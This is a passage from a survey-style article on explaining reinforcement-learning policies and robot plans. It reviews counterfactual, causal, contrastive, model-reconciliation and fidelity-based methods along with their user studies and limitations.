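The significance tests compare each kind of wording with the middle of the scale, not with the other kind, but the gap among non-experts is more than five points, large enough that a test is hardly necessary. Non-experts also gave slightly higher ratings to answers that compared two actions, while experts preferred answers about a single action.

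The trial measured only what people liked and did not ask them to predict anything. In at least one case, they may have been rating the same information in different units. For a robot looking for a table, one explanation gave a Q-value of 0.621 for moving right, and the other gave an 89.7 per cent chance of success. With a final reward of 1, the formula converts the first number into the second. Percentages are still a good choice because people understand them.

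A success rate also leaves out the drawbacks of each action. From the bottom middle square, the grid robot can reach the charger with certainty whether it starts by going north or west, so the 100 per cent success rate doesn't explain why it didn't go west.

### Changing the situation until the action changes

A counterfactual state is a situation close to the present one in which the agent would act differently. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, find the closest ones exactly, for agents whose state is a list of separate variables. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences between their numerical variables, plus one for each variable without an order, such as colour, that differs. A minimal counterfactual is then

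s* ∈ argmin d(s, s′), over all states s′ where π(s′) ≠ π(s)

The program checks which action the policy takes in every state one step away from the current state, then two steps away, and so on. It doesn't need access to the network's weights. Because it queries the policy itself rather than a surrogate, its answer always matches the policy's behavior. As it searches, it collects the surrounding states in which the action stays the same, which Elashkin and Grumberg call the robustness region.

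This method was tested on Taxi, a five-by-five grid in which a taxi collects a passenger from one of four landmarks and drives to another. When a fully trained taxi picked up a waiting passenger, the region around that decision had three states, which differed only in the passenger's destination. Moving the taxi one square, or moving the passenger to another landmark, changed the action, as it should for a pickup. When the same taxi was driving south towards a passenger, the region had 125 states. A half-trained taxi in the same position drove north, away from the passenger, and any one-step change altered its action. A small region is therefore a good sign for a pickup but a bad one for driving, so the person interpreting it has to know which to expect.

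An exact answer can still be unhelpful. When the grid robot is in the bottom middle square, one of the closest counterfactuals is the top middle square, where it goes east. This doesn't explain the role of the stairwell, which is not part of the state. The search may also return situations that could never occur, because it changes one variable at a time without checking whether the agent could reach the resulting state.

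In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) studied that problem in software that adapts to changing conditions. They used a simulated bike-sharing scheme in which an agent moves bikes between five stations based on 38 measurements, such as the weather and the number of bikes at each station. For 100 high-stakes states, they compared a neural network that generates counterfactuals with three versions of RACCER, a method that searches for states the agent could reach by a different series of actions.

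| Method | Time per explanation | Plausible states | Measurements changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL (generating network) | under 0.001 s | 82% | 69% |
| RACCER (tree search) | 191 s | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER-Advance (different future actions) | 35 s | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER-Rewind (different past actions) | 71 s | 100% | 59% |

The generating network also took more than half a day to train. The implausible states it generated broke basic rules, such as the limit on how many bikes a station can hold. RACCER avoids this, but an operator would wait half a minute to three minutes for each answer.

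The last column is the most discouraging. Even the best method changed about 12 of the 38 measurements, and a user who sees 12 differences can't tell which ones mattered. Gajcin and colleagues also accepted any change of action, so a state in which the agent moved seven bikes instead of six would count. Neither they nor Elashkin and Grumberg tested their explanations on users.

### Drawing the causes as a graph

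In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) try to estimate causes directly from recordings of an agent's behaviour. Experts first choose the quantities that matter. In MicroRTS, a small strategy game, these are the numbers of each type of unit on each side. For every pair of quantities, the system trains a model to predict how one changes, given the other and all the rest. It then uses the model to estimate what would happen if the second quantity were higher and everything else stayed the same. If at least 97.5 per cent of the estimates have the same sign, the system draws an arrow. It builds a global graph this way from whole recordings. For a local graph, it applies the same models to a single moment and adds a strength to each arrow.

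The local graphs correctly predicted 86 to 91 per cent of the agent's actions in four tasks. An ordinary decision tree was more accurate in the pole-balancing task (94 against 91 per cent) and less accurate in the other three, with the largest gap in MicroRTS (80 against 86 per cent).

Eight experienced strategy game players then predicted what would happen a few steps later in MicroRTS. They were right in 8 of 8 cases with the local graph. Without it they were right in 4 of 8, although they could look back at earlier moments and had importance scores for each feature. The researchers call the study exploratory, and eight answers per condition are too few to support a stronger claim. One player at first thought a pair of negative arrows between two kinds of unit was a contradiction, and needed to be told that the agent had to choose which of them to build.

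Calling the arrows causal assumes that the chosen quantities include everything that affects both ends of an arrow. These arrows come mostly from observation, whereas Atrey and colleagues intervened by moving the bricks. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller did test one change in simulation, giving the agent more heavy units, and the outcome matched the graph. They describe the graphs as surrogates for the policy's behaviour, not as a record of its internal reasoning. Many arrows also describe the game more than the agent. For example, more barracks lead to more soldiers for any player who uses them, because barracks produce soldiers.

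### Pictures against text

*Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) presents PolicyExplainer, which answers questions with diagrams. The system trains a decision tree on the agent's choices in every state, and the tree matches the policy at least 99 per cent of the time. It explains an action by showing the decision path. To explain why the agent didn't take another action, it finds the most similar state in which the agent would have taken it and shows the two paths side by side. Each path is a coloured band running across a row of features and their values.

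In one demonstration, a robot can carry two boxes but has learned to carry one at a time. When users ask why it passed a box without picking it up, they see that the pickup path requires the robot to be empty-handed.

Ten computer science students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning compared PolicyExplainer's pictures with text from Hayes and Shah's 2017 method, using the Taxi task. All ten preferred the pictures. The students also rated the pictures much easier to understand, and some gave up on the text.

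The comparison doesn't establish that pictures explain policies better than words, because the text listed every condition under which the agent takes an action, while the diagrams showed only one path, or the three most common paths when the question was about the action in general. Four of the ten mentioned that the pictures were more succinct. People could also consult PolicyExplainer's other panels, which showed information such as the agent's route and its Q-values. The students decided for themselves when they had understood, and nobody tested whether they had.

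The result is evidence against verbose text in particular. In the grid-world study by Alabdulkarim and colleagues, people found a heat map the hardest explanation to understand and a single sentence the easiest. A fair comparison would put PolicyExplainer's paths into short sentences, show half the participants the sentences and half the diagrams, and ask both groups what the taxi will do next.

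## Explaining why a planner chose one plan

A planner's model lists each action's requirements, effects and cost, so the planner can calculate the cost of a user's alternative. Hayes and Shah's system relies on a log, so it can only compare situations the agent has already been in.

### Planning again with the user's alternative

As a constructed example, a hospital robot has to take one parcel from the depot to the laboratory and another to the clinic. The trip from the depot takes 4 minutes to the laboratory and 6 to the clinic, and the two are 5 minutes apart. The robot plans to visit the laboratory first, and a nurse asks why it isn't going to the clinic first. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, answer such questions in four steps:

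1. Turn the question into a constraint, here "deliver to the clinic before the laboratory".
2. Add the constraint to the planner's model and leave the rest alone.
3. Run the same planner on the new model.
4. Show the two plans side by side with their costs.

| Plan | Route | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Depot, laboratory, clinic | 4 + 5 = 9 minutes |
| With the nurse's constraint | Depot, clinic, laboratory | 6 + 5 = 11 minutes |

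The answer is that going to the clinic first would take two minutes longer. The nurse can accept this or ask another question, which adds another constraint. The planner's model does not include urgency, so the nurse may also decide that the clinic's parcel is urgent and choose the slower plan.

The system forces an action into a plan by adding a fact to the goal that only this action can make true. In Krarup and colleagues' warehouse example, one robot, Jerry, moves two pallets while another, Tom, prepares the shelves. Tom passes the second pallet early on, so a user might ask why Tom doesn't load it. The plan in which Tom loads it has a cost of 23.502, compared with 20.003 for the original.

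Fifteen people who watched videos of three plans asked 168 questions, and Krarup and colleagues classed 89.9 per cent of them as contrastive questions about a particular decision. In Wachowiak and colleagues' study of household robots, only about a tenth of the questions were "why" questions. The results probably differ because Krarup and colleagues' participants already knew the planner's model and were looking at a finished plan, which left them little else to ask about.

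Sometimes the user's alternative is better than the planner's choice, because planners often have to stop before they have found the best plan. On the harder benchmark problems, many randomly generated constraints led to better plans than the original.

### Questions that leave the alternative open

In the largest group of questions, 75 of the 168, people asked why an action was in the plan at all. Krarup and colleagues treat any plan without that action as the alternative, but the person asking may have had a more specific alternative in mind.

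Naming an action doesn't always make clear what the user wants either. For the question of why Tom didn't set up shelf 4, the planner produced a plan in which he set it up but nobody used it. Krarup and colleagues then required the action to contribute to a goal. In the new plan, Tom put a pallet down on shelf 4 and picked it up again, which raised the plan's cost to 29.003. Both plans satisfy the constraint, but neither is likely to be what a user meant.

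If the user doesn't name an alternative, the system has to guess one. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studied belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, whose goals and ways of achieving them form a tree written by a programmer. These agents don't replan. A full explanation lists every goal, condition and preference behind an action, while a contrastive one keeps only those that distinguish the action from the alternative. When an agent fetched its own staff card to get coffee, the full explanation gave six reasons. The explanation of why it didn't borrow a colleague's card gave two, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it.

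Winikoff surveyed 161 people online and analysed the answers of 104, after removing those who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Participants read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones, and a third saw none.

| Explanation | Median trust in the robot (1–5) | Median trust in the drone (1–5) |
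|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| Full | 3.0 | 3.17 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |

(In one passage, the paper transposes the two figures for full explanations.) Contrastive explanations led to significantly more trust than full ones, but neither kind led to a significantly different level of trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read full explanations were significantly less sure that the system had acted correctly than people who read no explanation. The two kinds of explanation received similar ratings for quality and level of detail.

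When participants saw both versions together, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the rest. Where they preferred the full version, the contrastive one had left out an obvious reason. The software compared using a spatula with tossing the pancake, so the pancake robot's explanation was "because I have a spatula", which omitted that the first side was done. The drone's explanation for flying towards the charging station instead of charging was that it hadn't reached the station yet. A reader would more likely wonder why the drone wasn't guiding a rescuer, as it had agreed to do, and the reason for that was its low battery. Winikoff recommends letting users name the alternative themselves.

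In the drone's last two scenarios, the full explanations, as published, give its task as guiding a rescuer, when it was actually delivering supplies. The contrastive explanations don't contain this mistake, which may also account for some of the extra trust. The study measured only opinions, so it can't show whether either kind of explanation helped people predict what the systems would do.

### Alternatives that cannot be carried out

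The nurse may ask why the hospital robot doesn't make both deliveries within 8 minutes when no plan can do so. The planner can report that it found no plan, but this doesn't tell the nurse why. On larger problems, it may not be able to establish that the request is impossible. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 constrained problems, and their planner failed to solve 86 of them within its time limit, usually three minutes, without proving that any was unsolvable. It failed most often on questions that removed an action from the plan, in 30 of 120 cases, and participants had asked this kind of question most. When the planner did find a plan, it typically took less than four seconds longer than it had taken to find the original.

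Users are especially likely to suggest alternatives that the robot can't carry out in motion planning, which computes how a robot's body and joints should move through space. Few people can draw a path for a jointed arm without making it hit something. *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning* (Brandão, Canal and colleagues, 2021) therefore searches for the nearest path that the robot can follow. In one demonstration, the user wanted the robot to approach a handle from the front, but the path they drew caused a collision. The system showed a similar path for the user to confirm, with an explanation that it scored worse than the robot's own path by the planner's criteria.

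Their other explanations covered cases where the planner had failed or missed an option:

- A robot couldn't grasp a water tap. It would have succeeded without its speed limit and with the target 15 centimetres away from where it was.
- A planner found no way to move an arm from above a table to below it. It would have succeeded if it had started its search from a different rough path.
- A planner with 10 seconds to compute a path went round one side of a table. With 30 seconds, it would have found the user's path round the other side.

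Brandão and colleagues showed all four explanations to 29 roboticists with at least a year's experience of motion planning. Median satisfaction was 6 out of 7 for each explanation, compared with 4 for the way their usual planners explained failures. However, the first rating was for an example on a screen and the second was for a general impression of other software, and nobody tested what the roboticists had understood. Their comments are more useful than the ratings. Three said that the planner should have tried several starting paths by itself, and three wanted to know why the path round the other side took longer to find.

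### Correcting the user's picture of the task

Suppose the nurse believes that the robot can reach the clinic in 2 minutes by crossing a courtyard. The nurse will then expect going there first to take 7 minutes in total, so the robot's figure of 11 will look like a mistake. The nurse needs to know that the courtyard door is locked.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, designed a method for finding such facts. It compares the planner's model with the user's and looks for the fewest corrections that would make the robot's plan look right. A set of corrections is complete if

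C(π, M̂) = C*(M̂)

Here M̂ is the user's model after the corrections, C(π, M̂) is the cost of the robot's plan π in that model, and C*(M̂) is the cost of the best plan in it. The search starts from the user's model and changes one fact at a time to match the planner's, checking after each change whether the robot's plan is now the best.

The nurse might be unaware of three facts:

- The courtyard door is locked.
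- A new corridor connects the depot to the clinic in 3 minutes.
- Robots aren't allowed in the new corridor.

The first fact is enough for now, because without the courtyard the nurse would also expect the clinic-first route to take 11 minutes and the robot's route 9. But if a colleague mentions the new corridor the next day, going to the clinic first will seem to take only 8 minutes, and the robot's plan will look wrong again. Telling the nurse at the start that the door is locked and that robots can't use the new corridor would prevent this. Chakraborti and colleagues call the one-fact answer a minimally complete explanation. They call the two-fact answer, which still holds whatever else the user learns about the planner's model, a minimally monotonic explanation.

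In a follow-up study, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, 2018) asked 22 people to play a robot in a damaged building and justify its routes by correcting a teammate's outdated map. The 12 who only had to show that each route was correct and the best available mostly passed on every difference between the maps. The 10 who also had to use as little information as possible mostly gave the minimum. People therefore don't automatically keep explanations short, at least when the full list is manageable. The experiment didn't test whether such explanations help the person receiving them.

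The method also requires a model of what the user believes, written in the same formal language as the planner's model. The 2017 paper assumed this model was available, but acknowledged that in practice a system would have to learn it. The 2024 book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* still defines the problem in terms of the human's estimate of the robot's model. Brandão and colleagues expect the assumption to be hard to meet in motion planning, because it's difficult to know which obstacles or limits a user has overlooked.

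*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls it unrealistic to assume that an assistive robot has a complete model of its user's beliefs, since few users could describe everything they believe. Its system uses a language model to predict how the user's model differs from the robot's, based on the user's question and the robot's data. This avoids the need for a complete user model, but the prediction can be wrong because users can ask the same question for different reasons. For example, someone who asks "Why aren't you going to the clinic first?" might think the courtyard is open or might be waiting for an urgent parcel.

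Replanning requires only shared names for objects and actions, not the user's model. It also helps when the user knows all the facts but hasn't worked out their consequences. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that people can find the best plan in their heads once they have the right facts, which is reasonable for two deliveries but not for fifty.

Both procedures assume that the robot's model is correct. If a caretaker unlocked the courtyard door an hour ago and nobody updated the map, the new comparison will still come out at 11 minutes against 9, because it uses the same map. Model reconciliation would tell a nurse who knows the door is unlocked that it is locked. But *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) points out that giving an explanation can also reveal a mistake in the robot's model. A nurse who hears that the door is locked can go and check it, whereas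 "11 minutes instead of 9" doesn't show where the error might be.

### Explaining what the robot believes

So far the robot has had a single map, which may be wrong. Many robots have to plan without knowing the full state of the world, so the planner assigns a probability to each possible state and updates the probabilities as sensor readings arrive. Researchers call this set of probabilities a belief, and the planning problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Two robots with the same goals can act differently if their beliefs differ, so an explanation that mentions only goals leaves out part of the reason.

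Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, wrote sentence templates for each part of such a model, including the robot's belief, its sensor readings, their reliability and its goals. They tested some of the templates in an online game. A robot scouted buildings for gunmen and dangerous chemicals and told its human teammate whether each building was safe. The teammate then decided whether to spend time putting on protective gear. If the teammate entered a dangerous building without the gear, they died and the team had to start again.

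Wang and colleagues recruited 220 people and analysed data from 202, each of whom played three missions with the same robot. One version of the robot was always right. The other had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, and with that version the explanations made a large difference:

| Explanation from the faulty robot | Missions completed | Correct decisions | Trust (1–7) | Self-rated understanding (1–7) |
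|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2% | 71.9% | 4.31 | 3.66 |
| Readings from two sensors | 43.0% | 74.0% | 4.28 | 4.46 |
| Readings from three sensors | 93.7% | 87.0% | 6.07 | 5.71 |
| Confidence, as a percentage | 97.0% | 91.9% | 6.15 | 5.51 |

The two-sensor explanation covered the chemical sensor, the camera, and the robot's goals of keeping the teammate safe and saving time. Even players who realised that the camera was unreliable couldn't tell whether a building was safe. The third sensor was a microphone, which could pick up suspicious conversation where the camera detected nothing. A low confidence figure was just as useful, because people could use it to decide when to wear the gear regardless of the robot's assessment. Explanations had no significant effect with the robot that was always right.

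The confidence figure did not show that the camera was the problem, yet people who saw it rated their understanding almost as highly as those who saw three sensor readings. This concerned Wang and colleagues because someone who had to repair the robot would learn nothing from the percentage. The size of the improvement is also less certain than it appears in the table, because the two successful explanations came from a second round with new participants, and all 18 people with incomplete data had been in groups that received explanations.

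Uncertainty also complicates the comparison with a user's alternative, because the user may already know the outcome when they ask. In *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies*, Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg (2024) consider a simulated search for a missing person in which a user sees where the robot found the target and draws a more direct path to it. In that run, the user's path would have earned 334 points, against 270 for the robot's. Averaged over every place the target could have been, however, the robot's policy scored 0.731 for finding it and the user's path scored 0.296, with later finds counting for less. The explanation therefore has to describe the information the robot had when it set out.

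The comparison is a little unfair to the user, because the drawn path stays fixed whatever the sensors detect, while a real searcher would turn towards a promising reading. Kraske and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They did not test their explanations on people.

### Deciding when to justify advice

A robot that advises people while they work could explain every recommendation, but they would soon stop paying attention. In 2023, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, in *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a rule for choosing the moments that matter. It estimates the value V of a justification as

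V = max(αD, βT, γD + κT)

D is the gap between the reward the robot expects from its new route and the reward the person expects from the route they have in mind. T measures how much the two routes differ, with nearby squares counting for more. The designer sets the four weights and a threshold for interrupting, and the robot explains itself only when V exceeds that threshold. The robot can't observe which route the person has in mind, so it assumes they are still following its last recommendation.

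Ten graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction watched recordings of a treasure hunt in which drones advised a player. They rated how useful a justification would be at each point where one could appear. Justifications timed by the rule averaged 4.16 out of 5, compared with 2.74 for those given every four turns and 2.34 for those given every turn.

In the main study, 91 online workers played the game themselves. Some saw justifications based on outcomes, such as how many moves it would take to find a treasure on the old and new routes. Others saw the evidence behind the advice, as maps of how likely a treasure was at different locations. A third group saw only the advice.

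| Measure | Outcomes | Evidence | Advice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that followed the advice | 83% | 73% | 71% |
| Treasures found | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Time per move | 1.35 s | 2.06 s | 1.90 s |
| Trust (1–7) | 4.05 | 5.03 | 4.87 |
| Ease of interpreting the justification (1–7) | 4.28 | 5.20 | – |

People who saw outcomes found significantly more treasures than the other two groups, although they trusted the drones less than people who saw evidence did. The drones gave good advice, so players did well by following it, and an outcome such as "four moves instead of nine" is hard to dispute. The study did not measure whether anyone understood the drones better. It also used the timing rule for every justification, so the evidence for the rule comes from the ten students' ratings.

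Luebbers and colleagues recommend giving outcomes when the robot is more competent than the person or time is short, and evidence when the person's judgement is better. They didn't test unreliable drones, but they expect that people who saw only outcomes would have followed bad advice too. Their proposed augmented-reality display would switch between outcomes and evidence according to the drone's confidence in its advice. That would protect the user only if the drone were less confident when it was wrong, but a robot planning from an outdated map can be wrong and just as confident.

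## Checking a description against the policy on three kinds of task

Anyone who can run a policy, or who has a log of what it did, can check a description of it without recruiting participants. The usual checks are fidelity, coverage, length, contradictions between actions, and a trial run in which the description controls the agent. These checks can show that a description is false even when people like it and find it clear, but they can't show whether people understand it.

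### The checks on six squares

Suppose the robot on the six squares always starts in the bottom left corner and goes east, north, and east again into the charger, which earns it 7 points. Its log contains three squares, each appearing equally often. The table shows how four descriptions of this robot score on those squares, and the last column gives the points the robot would earn if it followed each description.

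| Description | Conditions | Squares covered | Squares with two answers | Fidelity | Reward when run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: north in the bottom row, east in the top row | 2 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 67% | 7 |
| B: east everywhere | 1 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 67% | −12 |
| C: north beside the stairwell, east beside the charger | 2 | 2 of 3 | 0 | 67% | 7 |
| D: east in the top row or the left column, north in the middle column | 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 100% | 7 |

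Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, a study of simple models that imitate neural-network policies, use the standard formula for fidelity:

F = (1/|S|) Σ 1[π̂(s) = π(s)]

Here π̂ is the description read as a rule, S is the set of states in the test, and the bracket equals 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they don't. The formula applies only when the actions come from a fixed list. For controllers that choose a quantity, such as how hard to accelerate, *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) measures the average squared difference between the two outputs.

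Some researchers use "fidelity" to mean how far an agent's performance drops when they remove the inputs an explanation marks as important. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this test. It suits saliency maps, but its score can't be compared with a rate of agreement.

A rate of agreement also needs a baseline. "East everywhere" scores 67 per cent on the grid just because the robot goes east two times out of three, so descriptions A and C do no better than always naming the most common action. Qian and colleagues found an extreme case in two Atari games, where one of their trained agents took the same action throughout and every model matched it trivially.

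One remedy is to score each action separately. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* defines an activation rate, which is the share of the moments when the agent took an action at which the rules also give that action. "East everywhere" gets 100 per cent for east and 0 for north, so its failure on north is visible. But the measure doesn't penalise a rule for applying too often. Description D gets 100 per cent for north, although its north rule also applies in the top middle square, where the robot goes east.

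Coverage is the share of states that fit at least one condition. Description C has no condition for the bottom left square. Leaving that square out gives a fidelity of 100 per cent, so a fidelity figure should be reported with the coverage. Terra and colleagues apply the nearest condition to such states. For the bottom left square, that is "beside the stairwell", one step away, so the robot goes north and the fidelity is 67 per cent.

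A description that covers more of a policy's behaviour can be less accurate. When Terra and colleagues' clustering method had to include every logged state, agreement with the policy averaged 63.1 per cent, against 67.4 per cent when it could leave out the rarest 30 per cent of each cluster. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, whose explanations name an agent's goals, let the user control this trade-off by setting a commitment threshold. This is the lowest probability of reaching a goal at which the explanation may attribute that goal to the agent. A high threshold gives reliable explanations of a small part of the behaviour. In one layout of the cooking game Overcooked, an agent never reached a state in which it could fulfil any of the goals they had proposed, so the method could not explain anything it did there.

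Lengths are hard to compare because researchers count different things. Terra and colleagues count conditions, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues count the numbers a reader would need to know. *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (2025) counts nodes, and lists a decision tree for a pole-balancing controller with 126 tests. Converting trees to a kind of diagram meant to be more compact reduced the number of tests from 8,648 to 1,332 for a controller called 10rooms, but increased it from 126 to 206 for the pole-balancing controller.

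A short description can still be unreadable. One of Qian and colleagues' trees for Ms. Pacman reaches a decision in three tests, but these check things like whether feature 13, an unnamed output of a neural network, is above 0.81.

Terra and colleagues count a contradiction when the same condition appears under more than one action. This misses contradictions between different conditions that overlap. Description D, for example, gives different actions for "top row" and "middle column", and both conditions apply in the top middle square. The count is still zero because the two conditions are different.

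Running a description as a controller requires a rule for settling such conflicts. Terra and colleagues weight each condition by how often the agent took the action in question when the condition held, then choose the action with the largest total weight. The robot went east every time it was in the top row, so that condition adds 1 to the total for east. It went north only half the time it was in the middle column, so that condition adds 0.5 to the total for north, and the controller chooses east. A and B each get one square in three wrong, and the other checks can't tell them apart. The trial run can, because A's mistake sends the robot along an equally good route while B's sends it down the stairs.

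### Three controllers from 2017

Hayes and Shah demonstrated their method on a grid world, a task with continuous dynamics and an industrial task.

| Task | Controller | Predicates | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery on a 4 × 4 grid | Table of Q-values | 9 | 512 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Neural network | 10 | 1,024 |
| Inspecting parts on a conveyor belt | Hand-written rules | 6 | 64 |

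They checked the generated descriptions by comparing them with ones experts had written. How much a match proves depends on what information the experts had, which differed for each task.

The delivery grid has 16 squares and a table of values, so a patient person could work out what the agent does everywhere. An expert's description of the agent's behavior is therefore almost as reliable as a list of correct answers. If the generated sentence differs from the expert's description, one of the two is wrong, and checking the table will show which.

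Nobody can read the pole-balancing network in this way. An expert can say what a sensible controller would do, such as push the cart towards the side on which the pole is falling, but that describes the task as much as the network. If a generated sentence matches the expert's account, that shows only that it is plausible. *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs in the Context of Reinforcement Learning* (Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao, 2021), which rebuilt this experiment, notes that Hayes and Shah allowed for "the occasional presence of incorrect actions" by the network. The 2017 comparison didn't test how much those actions affected the agent's performance or the explanations.

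Because a person had coded the inspection robot's controller, the full correct answer was known, and the generated sentence could be checked against it. But the most industrial of the three cases therefore involved no learned policy. Hand-written rules tend to use the same concepts as the predicates, since people write both, but a network trained on camera images may not divide its situations by those concepts at all.

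Hayes and Shah also propose having non-experts diagnose faults. In a case like the dirty camera at the parts feeder, the worker doesn't have to read code, but does have to notice that the robot's answer matches what the robot registered and not what is actually there.

No users took part in any of the three demonstrations. They show that the system can produce this kind of answer for very different controllers, but not whether a worker who received one would find the fault. User tests with inspection robots came later.

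### Letting the description balance the pole

Climent and colleagues wanted a check that didn't depend on an expert's opinion. They rebuilt the pole-balancing explanation with the ten predicates from 2017 and used it to control the cart. At each step, their program queried the explanation with "What will you do when you are in this state?" and carried out the answer.

Five of the ten predicates describe the pole as falling left, falling right, stabilising from the left, stabilising from the right, or standing up. The other five describe the cart as moving left, moving right, far left, far right, or near the middle. "Falling left" means the pole leans left and is turning further left, while "stabilising" means it leans one way and is turning the other way.

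When the controller used these predicates, the pole fell or the cart ran off the track in a high percentage of runs. The trained network did far better. The sentences had made sense to readers, but Climent and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to hold the pole steady at a tilt by keeping the cart moving, which none of the ten predicates could express. After they added two more, "stuck left" and "stuck right", the controller worked.

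Under the published definition of these two predicates, a pole is stuck if it isn't standing up, falling or stabilising. Taken literally, that covers only a tilted pole whose speed is exactly zero, which would almost never happen in a continuous simulation. The program probably allowed some tolerance. Either way, the trial run revealed a fault in the description that reading it had not.

The full test used 105 networks at different stages of training, each with its own policy graph. Success meant keeping the pole up for 200 steps.

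| What chose each action | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| The trained network | 78.65% |
| The policy graph | 78.16% |
| Either of these, at random | 72.95% |
| The network or a random action, at random | 5.54% |
| Random actions only | 0% |

The mixed controllers are a clever addition. If the graph's actions conflicted with the network's strategy, alternating between the graph and the network should ruin performance, as mixing in random actions did. Alternating lowered performance by less than six percentage points.

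However, the totals hide a lot of disagreement between the network and the graph. Climent and colleagues ran all the controllers from the same starting positions and compared how far the cart moved in each run. The correlation between network and graph was only 0.26 for the cart's movement and 0.55 for the pole's, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The graph also failed more often than the network between about steps 25 and 50, probably because it handled a steeply tilted pole badly. They conclude that the explanations capture the agent's general strategy but may not be precise about every case. A user could therefore rely on such a description as a global explanation, but should be more careful when using it to explain a single action, such as why the cart has just moved left.

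The graph also did better than some of the networks it described. For agents trained for between 10,000 and 40,000 steps, it kept the pole up in more than 80 per cent of runs, while the networks did so in fewer than 80 per cent. The graph takes the most frequent action in each group of states, which may have averaged out the networks' mistakes. A user who learned from this graph would therefore expect a partly trained agent to be more reliable than it was.

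### Why one test per feature produced no answer

Terra and colleagues got no description for CartPole or Mountain Car from the 2017 method, because at least one action had been taken under every combination of high and low values. CartPole has four features (the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and speed of the pole), which give only 16 combinations, and Mountain Car has two, which give four, so a log of 10,000 steps soon covers them all. *Modified Quine-McCluskey Method* (2012) treats this as the worst case, because when every combination of inputs is present, the expression shrinks to the constant "true". If the action is pushing left, for example, the description would say that the agent always pushes left.

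The predicates from 2017 may have avoided this because they match the distinctions that matter for balancing. When the pole leans left, an agent will push left if the pole is falling and may push right if it is already swinging back. A test of the angle alone doesn't distinguish these cases, while "falling left" is true only when the pole needs a push to the left.

But joining the two features can't be the whole reason, because the reduction can combine separate tests on them. "The angle is low and the pole's speed is low" describes the same states as "falling left" if both thresholds are at zero. The other predicates probably helped. With "standing up" and three positions for the cart, the ten predicates divide the states into about 48 combinations that can occur, three times as many as Terra and colleagues had, so fewer of them contain a mixture of actions. It also matters that Terra and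 colleagues reduced each action's full log, including rare choices.

Nobody has run the two sets of predicates through the same version of the method, so we don't know how much each cause contributed. The failure is at least obvious, whereas the poor controller that Climent and colleagues found came from a description that read well but was missing a concept.

### High agreement, poor control

Terra and colleagues also ran the extracted rules as controllers. The table gives their average results for two-level predicates, over several ways of setting the thresholds and weights.

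| Task | Method | Agreement with the policy | Normalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Clustering | 73.2% | 17.4 |
| Mountain Car | Clustering | 75.1% | −83.3 |
| Moon landing | Clustering | 41.4% | −35.2 |
| Moon landing | 2017 method | 42.8% | −69.2 |

Terra and colleagues divided each reward by the size of the largest reward in that task, positive or negative, and multiplied by 100. In CartPole, where the agent earns points for every step the pole stays up, 100 is the best result. In Mountain Car, where the agent loses a point for every step, −100 is a failed run. The scaled rewards therefore can't be compared between tasks, and they aren't percentages of what the original agent earned.

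In CartPole, the rules chose the network's action 73 per cent of the time but balanced the pole badly. Climent and colleagues' half-random controller, which follows the network for half its steps and guesses for the rest, helps to explain why. CartPole has only two actions, so a guess matches the network's choice half the time, and the controller should agree with the network on about 75 per cent of steps, roughly the same as the rules. It succeeded in only 5.54 per cent of runs.

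Errors in the rules matter less in Mountain Car. With five levels per feature, the rules agreed with the policy 91.6 per cent of the time and got the car up the hill in some of the runs, for a normalised reward of −68.8. Adjusting the thresholds to remove duplicated conditions raised the reward to −63.2. Higher agreement still didn't always bring a higher reward. Rules with six levels agreed with the policy more often than rules with two (90.5 against 87.9 per cent), but earned a lower reward (−81.7 against −69.7).

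The overall rate also makes the two-level rules for Mountain Car look better than they are. Their average agreement drops from 75.1 to 59.6 per cent when every action counts equally, no matter how often the agent takes it, presumably because the rules did worst on the least frequent actions.

In the moon-landing task, the 2017 method had slightly higher agreement but lost about twice as much reward as clustering. Neither set of rules could land the craft reliably, and neither describes the policy well, since agreement was near 40 per cent.

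Fidelity and performance diverge most clearly in the antenna-tilting simulation. Terra and colleagues report the simulation's rewards as plain totals over 20 steps, with a maximum of 20.

| Rules | Agreement | States not covered | Conditions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method, two levels | 72.0% | 0% | 17.0 | 10.54 |
| Clustering, two levels | 70.4% | 2.3% | 16.8 | 10.88 |
| Clustering, six levels, tuned for fidelity | 80.2% | 2.9% | 20.0 | 10.10 |
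| Clustering, six levels | 78.9% | 3.0% | 21.4 | 9.94 |
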